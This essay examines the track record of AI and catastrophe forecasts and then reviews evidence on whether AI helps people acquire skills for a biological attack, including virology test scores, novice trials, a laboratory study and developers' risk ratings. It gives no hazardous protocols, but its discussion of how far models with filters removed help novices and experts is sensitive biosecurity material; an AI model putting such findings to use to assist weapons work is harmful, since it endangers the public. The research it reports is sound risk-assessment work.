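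The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000. Climate experts were further off on both.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two trivial rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The questions favoured these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median panellist was substantially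 underestimating progress.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. The starting figures for the five benchmarks below include results from OpenAI's o3 model.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
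| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

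Most of these respondents had found the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X. They were not typical of the public, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because their starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

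The missed forecast on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the test more than the pace of AI progress. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had faulty checks that reject correct answers. Scores can level off because AI systems have stopped improving or because the remaining problems are faulty.

### A doubling time that changed

METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, has no maximum score, so it should be easier to extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the suggested speed-up rested on only six data points, but results from later systems confirmed it, and the doubling time for the most recent ones is about 3.5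 months. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg in *Old/New*, based on METR's data up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months, that would reach about 5 hours by February 2026, and doubling every 3.5 months, a little over 12. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. The estimate is uncertain, and METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, but it is much closer to the faster trend. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 116, so a forecaster who extends "the METR trend" should specify the doubling time.

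Researchers cannot score the trend much further with the same tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, bases a story on several such trends. In the story, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon far surpass people. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives its estimate that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

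That figure depends on how the group combined 15 numerical predictions. Seven concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep computing from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75% and the median is 84%, so the group, which was grading its own work, chose a less flattering number.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

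At 65% of the original pace, the rapid takeover of AI research would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved that estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These grades cover only the scenario's uneventful first year, so they provide evidence about how fast AI is improving but almost no evidence about whether the later events would follow.

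A forecast that combines several trends can also go wrong because of an error in one of them. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy, partly from trends in spending, computing prices and the efficiency of algorithms. A retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the *AI 2027* grading, finds that she was close on spending and prices but underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed that their efficiency would improve by 30% a year, mainly from a study of one task on which progress was already slow, but it improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, efficiency grows less than 4-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

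### What extrapolates and what does not

Costs extrapolate well when a technology has been getting cheaper for years and people have measured its cost in the same unit throughout. Even then, a ten-year forecast can easily be off by a factor of two or more. Hydrogen from renewable electricity had no such record, and forecasters were counting on a price drop that had not yet happened. Benchmark scores extrapolate well for about a year. Over three years, people have badly underestimated them, and many benchmarks do not stay useful for much longer than that.

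Extrapolations of social effects have a worse record. Revenue, public concern and the spread of new machinery depend on what customers, voters and governments decide, and the data usually cover only a few years. The errors go in both directions, so a forecaster cannot correct them by always predicting more, or less, than the trend.

Forecasts of when unprecedented events will happen are even less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Whether or not that claim holds up, the forecast was a sensible guess about the direction of progress but a poor one about the year.

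A catastrophe has no past values to extrapolate, so forecasters need some other argument to link a trend to the event. Their scores on short-term questions have not shown whose argument to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on such questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero.

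## How much should past failures lower belief in a new warning?

If forecasters have often wrongly predicted disaster, people have some reason to doubt the next forecast before they read it. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, applies this argument to AI. He cites Bertrand Russell's odds against human survival and Ehrlich's predictions of famine. He also cites S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who forecast in 1970 that 75% of living animal species would be extinct before 2000, and the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell, who predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, with war, starvation and possibly human extinction to follow. Bailey concludes that people should be somewhat skeptical of fears about AI.

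### The argument from failed predictions

A longer history strengthens the argument. Mueller starts after the First World War, when politicians expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1945 H. G. Wells declared that the end of "everything we call life" was close. A 1982 best-seller, *The Fate of the Earth*, said humanity would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and dying out. After the Cold War ended with almost no fighting, Mueller argues, people became alarmed about Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now AI.

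On this account the feared danger keeps changing while the level of alarm stays much the same. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes the demand for technological apocalypses as much greater than the supply. If people sound the alarm whether or not there is a danger, the alarm is poor evidence of one. Bayes' rule shows how poor:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

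Suppose we put the chance of some disaster at 2% before hearing from experts. If experts warn about 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones, a warning triples the odds and raises the chance to about 6%. If they warn about 90% of imaginary dangers too, the chance stays at 2%.

A long run of false alarms can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot push the probability of a catastrophe below what the other evidence supports. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast doesn't change the chance that there is a fire. Any measurements that come with the warning still count, because readers can check them for themselves. Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern of past failures.

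In March 2023, signers of an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and to build such systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Bailey also objects that this would take nearly perfect foresight, which people lack, so developers should learn by trial and error. But trial and error is safe only if the errors are small enough to recover from, and predicting whether they will be also takes foresight.

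### Which cases belong in the record?

A base rate depends on the reference class, and the essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that forecasters have no clear way to judge which class is right.

The widest reference class is every forecast that technology would end civilisation. None has come true, so the probability assigned to the next one depends on how many failures the critic has collected. Laplace's rule of succession gives about 5% after 20 failures and 0.5% after 200. A critic who finds another 180 failed forecasts can therefore cut the estimate about tenfold, even though nothing about AI has changed.

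Critics also choose their examples because the predictions failed. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an example chosen this way is almost no evidence, since everyone already knew that some fears are groundless. An opponent can reply with tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people feared too little. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a reason to expect dangerous AI.

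Some entries on the critics' lists aren't failures. CSIS includes a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill "tens of millions of people in a short time" because, it says, COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and other estimates are higher, so the forecast was close. CSIS also calls nuclear war a real existential threat, so by its own account at least one of the great fears was justified even though the disaster never came. Bailey counted Campbell's oil forecast as a failure in 2023, about a year after the predicted peak, which is very early to judge.

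In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, most of them from a handful of books and articles. They found four cases in which a government had acted and later science gave high confidence that the danger did not exist: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and another third were unresolved.

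The count of four mistaken warnings is too low. The definition leaves out false alarms that no government acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objected that it called highly uncertain risks "real", partly by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The evidence on some cases has also changed since the study. Hansen and Tickner called the evidence on mobile phones unresolved, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that the phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

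The list left out the warnings that everyone agrees were right, so even a correct count can't show how often warnings are wrong.

A better sample exists for health hazards. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971. He took them from a list an earlier researcher had published in 1977, which chose cases because they were controversial, regardless of how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. But most were about particular drugs, chemicals and devices, and such warnings are easier to test than warnings that civilisation will end.

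### How often have catastrophes happened?

Another approach is to count past disasters instead of forecasts. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and finds 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The threshold is high, since 1% of today's population is more than 80 million people, far more than COVID has killed.

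Above that threshold, the frequency was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed. An event that kills 10% should therefore be a tenth as likely as one that kills 1%, with a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

The true rates may be higher than these, because historians know less about earlier centuries. But the world has been much calmer since about 1960, so the current rates may be lower. Using a lower threshold of 0.1% of the population, Steinhardt counted nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one of each in the second. Better farming probably explains the fall in famines, and that improvement may last, but he is less sure that the peace will.

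No new technology appears on Steinhardt's list as a direct cause, which he treats as a reason to start with a low estimate for AI. The list somewhat understates technology's role, since it counts the Second World War as a war, although aircraft and modern artillery made it far deadlier. Steinhardt also compares AI with the causes that do appear. Pathogens spread by copying themselves and armies succeed by coordinating, and AI systems may be able to do both. Counting past events gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he adds 10 percentage points because of this resemblance. Two-thirds of his total therefore depends on that judgement.

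The table shows how much the choice of class matters.

| Cases counted | Record | Estimate for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that technology would end civilisation | None came true | 5% after 20 failures, 0.5% after 200 |
| Climate projections based on measured physics | 14 of 17 matched, after correction for actual emissions | 82% |
| Health warnings about technology, 1948–1971 | 18 of 31 were valid | 58% |
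| New technologies as a direct cause of 1% of humanity dying within a decade | None | Low, but nobody agrees how many technologies to count |
| Years since 1500 | 11 events that killed 1% of humanity | 2% a year, from all causes |

A warning about AI and biological attack fits none of these rows well. Researchers can measure the first step, whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work, so that step resembles the climate projections. The later steps depend on what attackers and health services do, and forecasts of human behaviour have a much worse record.

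### What quiet years prove

People who doubt a warning often point out that nothing has happened yet. If the risk is the same every year, at *p*, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set an upper bound on the risk at the value of *p* that would have made such a quiet period only 5% likely:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 25 years without a disaster, the upper bound on the risk is about 11% a year. A risk that high would cause a disaster every nine years on average, so the record rules out only very high risks.

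Quiet years are even less useful for choosing between two low estimates. In one expert survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% before a certain advance in AI and 1.5% after it. The chance of 25 quiet years is 93% if the risk is a constant 0.3%, and 69% if it is 1.5%, so such a run is only 1.35 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would end up 58% confident in the lower one. It would take nearly 250 quiet years for the ratio to reach 20 to 1.

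Nobody knows whether the last 25 years included a major human-caused epidemic. If COVID came from a laboratory, they included one, and one event in 25 years favours the 1.5% figure by almost four to one.

The inference is even weaker if the risk changes over time. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years. The chance of 25 years without a disaster is then 86%, close to the 93% for a constant risk of 0.3%, so a quiet record is little help in telling the two apart. Yet the chance of a disaster in the following ten years is 39% if the risk keeps doubling and 3% if it stays constant. If the risk is falling, a quiet past would instead overstate the present danger.

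Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often disasters happen. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. If disasters kept pace with economic growth, they would be far more frequent now than before. He doubts the data fit this idea but has not tested it.

Waiting will not soon settle the larger argument about AI either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 20% is about 0.3% a year, so even the concerned group could expect 25 years without a catastrophe.

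### When nobody is left to keep the record

Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so the number on record is always zero, however dangerous the world has been. Judging such forecasts by their record therefore involves survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to observe them.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe a different outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is still evidence against Russell's odds.

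Survivorship bias does not excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction, because a famine that killed 10% of humanity would have left 90% alive to record it. Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten about the usual examples, since forecasters of overpopulation and global cooling expected many people to die, but not everyone. He adds that prophecies of mass death have often come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, but he does not say who predicted them.

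Smaller disasters are also evidence about larger ones. If engineered epidemics follow anything like Steinhardt's 1/*r* pattern, a world at serious risk from the largest would also have many smaller ones, and survivors would record them. The absence of such epidemics is therefore some evidence against that risk. This reasoning fails for a danger that arrives all at once, as some people expect of superintelligent AI. The historical record can neither refute nor support a forecast of that kind.

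### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

The record of failed apocalyptic predictions is shorter than the investor Sarah Guo suggested at a New York Times conference in December 2024, when she said that people had once considered everything "from trains to electricity" the end of the world. Victorian doctors feared that railway travel caused madness, and fatal accidents made New Yorkers afraid of overhead electric wires, but these were fears of injury rather than apocalypse. The magazine Palladium finds no popular expectation of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, and only one partial match in the late nineteenth century, a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out.

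At the same event the journalist Kevin Roose made the narrower charge that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The usual reply is that the advocates rarely predicted that those systems would. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as disinformation. The 2023 open letter gave no date for a disaster. That year the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be judged a failure until 2043.

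The reply is mostly right. A driver who wears a seat belt isn't predicting a crash, and people can reasonably ask for rules against an unlikely danger. But a proposed rule is some evidence of where its supporters think the danger begins. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls starting at a level of computing power that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. Llama 2 did no catastrophic harm. That is strong evidence against the view that a catastrophe was likely at that level, but very weak evidence against an estimate of 1%. A forecast with no date can't be proved wrong, so it shouldn't earn its author credit for accuracy.

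Recent warnings are easier to check. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the reaction in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Mueller complains that if humanity survives, such forecasters can claim to have been "90 percent right". Survival can't discredit a single forecast of this kind, but the results of a large set of them could. If someone correctly gave 30 independent disasters a 10% chance each, there would be only a 4% chance that none happened.

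### What a missed deadline should cost

How far belief should fall depends on how confident the failed forecast was. Suppose a theory of disaster is 50% likely to be correct, and the disaster cannot happen if the theory is wrong. The table shows how likely the theory is to be correct after its deadlines pass without the disaster.

| Chance the theory gave of disaster by each deadline | After one missed deadline | After two |
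|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 47% | 45% |

Morgenthau's "ineluctable" third world war belongs in the top row, and most current estimates of extinction from AI are nearer the bottom row. A failed prediction should also count mainly against the theory behind it. Ehrlich's mistake should lower trust in anyone who assumes that farmers and families will not adapt, but it has little bearing on whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus.

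A forecaster who misses a deadline and announces a later one with the same confidence has skipped this calculation, and deserves less trust each time. Changing a date is reasonable if the forecaster explains what new evidence caused the change. The AI Futures Project, for instance, graded its predictions before moving its dates. The same standard applies to reassuring forecasts. People who were very confident that AI would not reach some level by 2025, and were wrong, should have become less confident about the next level.

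Past failures are also a reason to ask what might slow the predicted danger, and whether the forecaster has accounted for it. The overpopulation forecasts left out falling birth rates and better seeds. For an engineered epidemic, the equivalents are vaccines, checks on DNA orders and changes in behaviour. A forecaster who expects these to take effect too late should explain why.

Mazur also found that warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference. On that basis, a laboratory experiment on whether AI helps novices deserves more weight than a resignation letter, even a widely shared one. A warning's source is only a rough guide, though, since Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist and a citizen when she warned about the pesticide DDT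 in *Silent Spring* (1962).

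## What do tests show about AI and the skills needed for a biological attack?

AI systems now outscore experts on written tests of laboratory virology. But when novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in 2025, access to AI made little difference to how many completed the main tasks. Much of the dispute about AI and biological attack is over which result is the better guide to the risk.

Most of the tests involve large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet.

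### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. It has 322 questions about practical virology lab problems, such as why an experiment failed, and some include images. The questions cover methods that people could misuse but leave out openly hazardous material. Epoch AI notes that many of them depend on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to explain in words.

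On a virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. eWeek reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

These scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked right only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. An expert with an 80% chance of judging each of seven statements correctly would get the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷), assuming the judgements are independent. With an 89% chance on each statement, that would rise to 44%. So although o3 scored twice as high as the experts, its advantage on each statement may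 have been much smaller.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts.

The questions come from specialists who already know which details matter. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough to get a useful answer. A model's score is therefore better evidence of how much the model could help an expert than of how much it could help a beginner.

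### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with either LLMs and the internet or the internet alone. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest.

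Novices with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract calls them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The table shows this study's VCT results beside the others.

| Who took the VCT | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
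| Expert virologists with the internet only | 22.1% |
| Novices with LLMs, mostly from 2025 | 27.7% |
| o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% |

Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, but they often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices using LLMs scored 25%. Some novices evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

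The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with LLMs scored 28% on its biology questions, while the best model alone scored 21%. That result is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the test's questions online, and the researchers stopped using the test early.

LLMs gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. Much of the benefit on the other tasks may therefore have come from LLMs helping novices find the right information, although the researchers had also left out part of the instructions for the virology task.

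About 90% of the participants with LLMs showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. The evidence for that is limited because at least some of the tests deliberately avoid openly hazardous material, so their questions are less likely to trigger a refusal.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on work requires skills that a computer test cannot measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

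Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus used was harmless. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The LLMs were the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each sample came from.

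The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the true effect of LLMs could have been anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

Some of the other results favoured the LLM group:

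- **Growing cells:** 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with LLMs succeeded about six days earlier on average.
- **Separate tasks:** the LLM group had a higher success rate in four of the five.
- **Partial progress:** the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group completed 21 of them.

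Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that LLMs helped at all at 86%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers had not planned it, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same result.

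The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from LLMs, but its results do count against the large effect the researchers had planned to detect, a rise in the success rate from about 19% without LLMs to 40% with them. The researchers and outside forecasters had both been too optimistic. At the success rates that actually occurred, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

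Between the second week and the eighth, participants with LLMs lowered their opinion of how much the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image of their work to a model, but participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

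In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt to make a dangerous virus. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. In other ways it was harder, because participants had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could take longer. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's two funders, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

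### Failures before the hands-on work

The low success rate could mean that novices lacked manual skill, or that the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, tried to separate the two explanations. The researchers reviewed participants' conversations with the LLMs and checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had done in the DNA assembly task.

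Before starting the hands-on part of this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which an LLM could in principle do from the information available. The original analysis found that 56 people in the LLM group had asked for the correct materials and that 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those, so the low success rate is weaker evidence than it first seemed that manual skill was the main obstacle.

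Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made both choices correctly in their last attempt. If the 12 successes are counted against those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The models often gave wrong advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

This makes a larger benefit from newer models more plausible, but it does not measure one. The 29 people who chose correctly were probably more careful or capable than the others, yet only 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The others might have done worse even with perfect advice. If better models had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes on this task instead of 12. Participants would still have had to produce the virus, which was a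 separate task.

The 41% figure also covers only people who had LLMs, so estimating uplift requires comparing them with people who didn't. Showing that a 2026 model answers an old question correctly can't replace observing a novice use the model in a laboratory.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

People who doubt the danger often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot supply. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest case for this barrier in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Drawing on the history of government weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, she argued that written instructions and materials are not enough, because much of the necessary skill belongs to teams who have worked together for years.

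Jia, Bostock and Mak replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026) that the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, some is muscle memory, and some is spread across a team. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills.

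They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers, but they are weaker evidence about what someone could do alone and in secret.

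The Active Site trial is more relevant, and it partly supports both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. But only nine of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks. Basic techniques seem to be a weaker barrier than many people assumed, though combining them into a longer project remains difficult.

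LLMs may also supply some of the knowledge that people call tacit. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may use the word because it takes years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind and connect them. A model trained on a vast amount of text might connect them without that experience. That could explain its high score on the VCT, but someone who knows why an experiment failed may still lack the manual skill to perform it.

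### Do novices or trained people gain more?

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, partly because people with expertise can recognise bad advice. When Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing details and poor strategic judgement.

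Safeguards may widen this gap. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms while withholding practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people could still use the general advice to choose a research direction.

Some trials have compared people with different levels of training, mostly on written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise when they used a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

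By contrast, novices made large gains in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible because "who gains more" can refer to relative improvement or to final ability. A beginner who goes from 5% to 17% improves more than threefold but may still be less capable than an expert who barely improves.

The number of people in each group who try an attack matters too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a trained person's from 5% to 10%. If 1,000 novices and ten trained people try, AI adds 0.9 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the trained people. If only 100 novices try, AI adds 0.09 among them, and the trained people are the greater concern. Tests of skill can't settle which group is the greater concern, because the answer also depends on how many people in each group want to attack.

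### What biological design tools add

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, whereas working out one by experiment used to take months or years.

LLMs mainly help more people do what specialists can already do. Design tools could extend what specialists can do, for example by suggesting proteins that do not exist in nature. LLMs are therefore more relevant to attacks with known pathogens, while design tools raise the possibility of new ones. The experts Transformer interviewed doubted that even the best virologists could now use AI to create a pathogen that was lethal, highly contagious and hard to detect.

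A design is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, and living things often behave differently from models. Using design tools also takes expertise. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could do little with the results.

That second obstacle may be shrinking, because LLMs can increasingly run design tools and explain the output in ordinary language. SecureBio tests this ability with nine tasks that involve planning and carrying out a protein design. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models once SecureBio allowed for refusals, but it refused so often that the comparison is uncertain. The test runs entirely on a computer, so a good score does not show that the resulting protein would work.

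Most design tools are freely available and have few safeguards. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that tools with more potential for misuse were about as likely to be open as other tools.

### How developers rate their own models

In July 2025 ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, became the first product that OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk. The rating applies to models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra has the same rating for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

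Anthropic's CB-1 category covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections as Opus 5. The company again decided not to treat Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-2 capabilities, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

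Companies assign all of these ratings to their own models. Outside testers do some of the work, but the companies write the definitions and make the final decision. They have a reason to avoid a high rating, because it obliges them to add costly protections, but a high rating also advertises a powerful product. When a company treats a model as dangerous, it may be doing so as a precaution because it could not rule the danger out.

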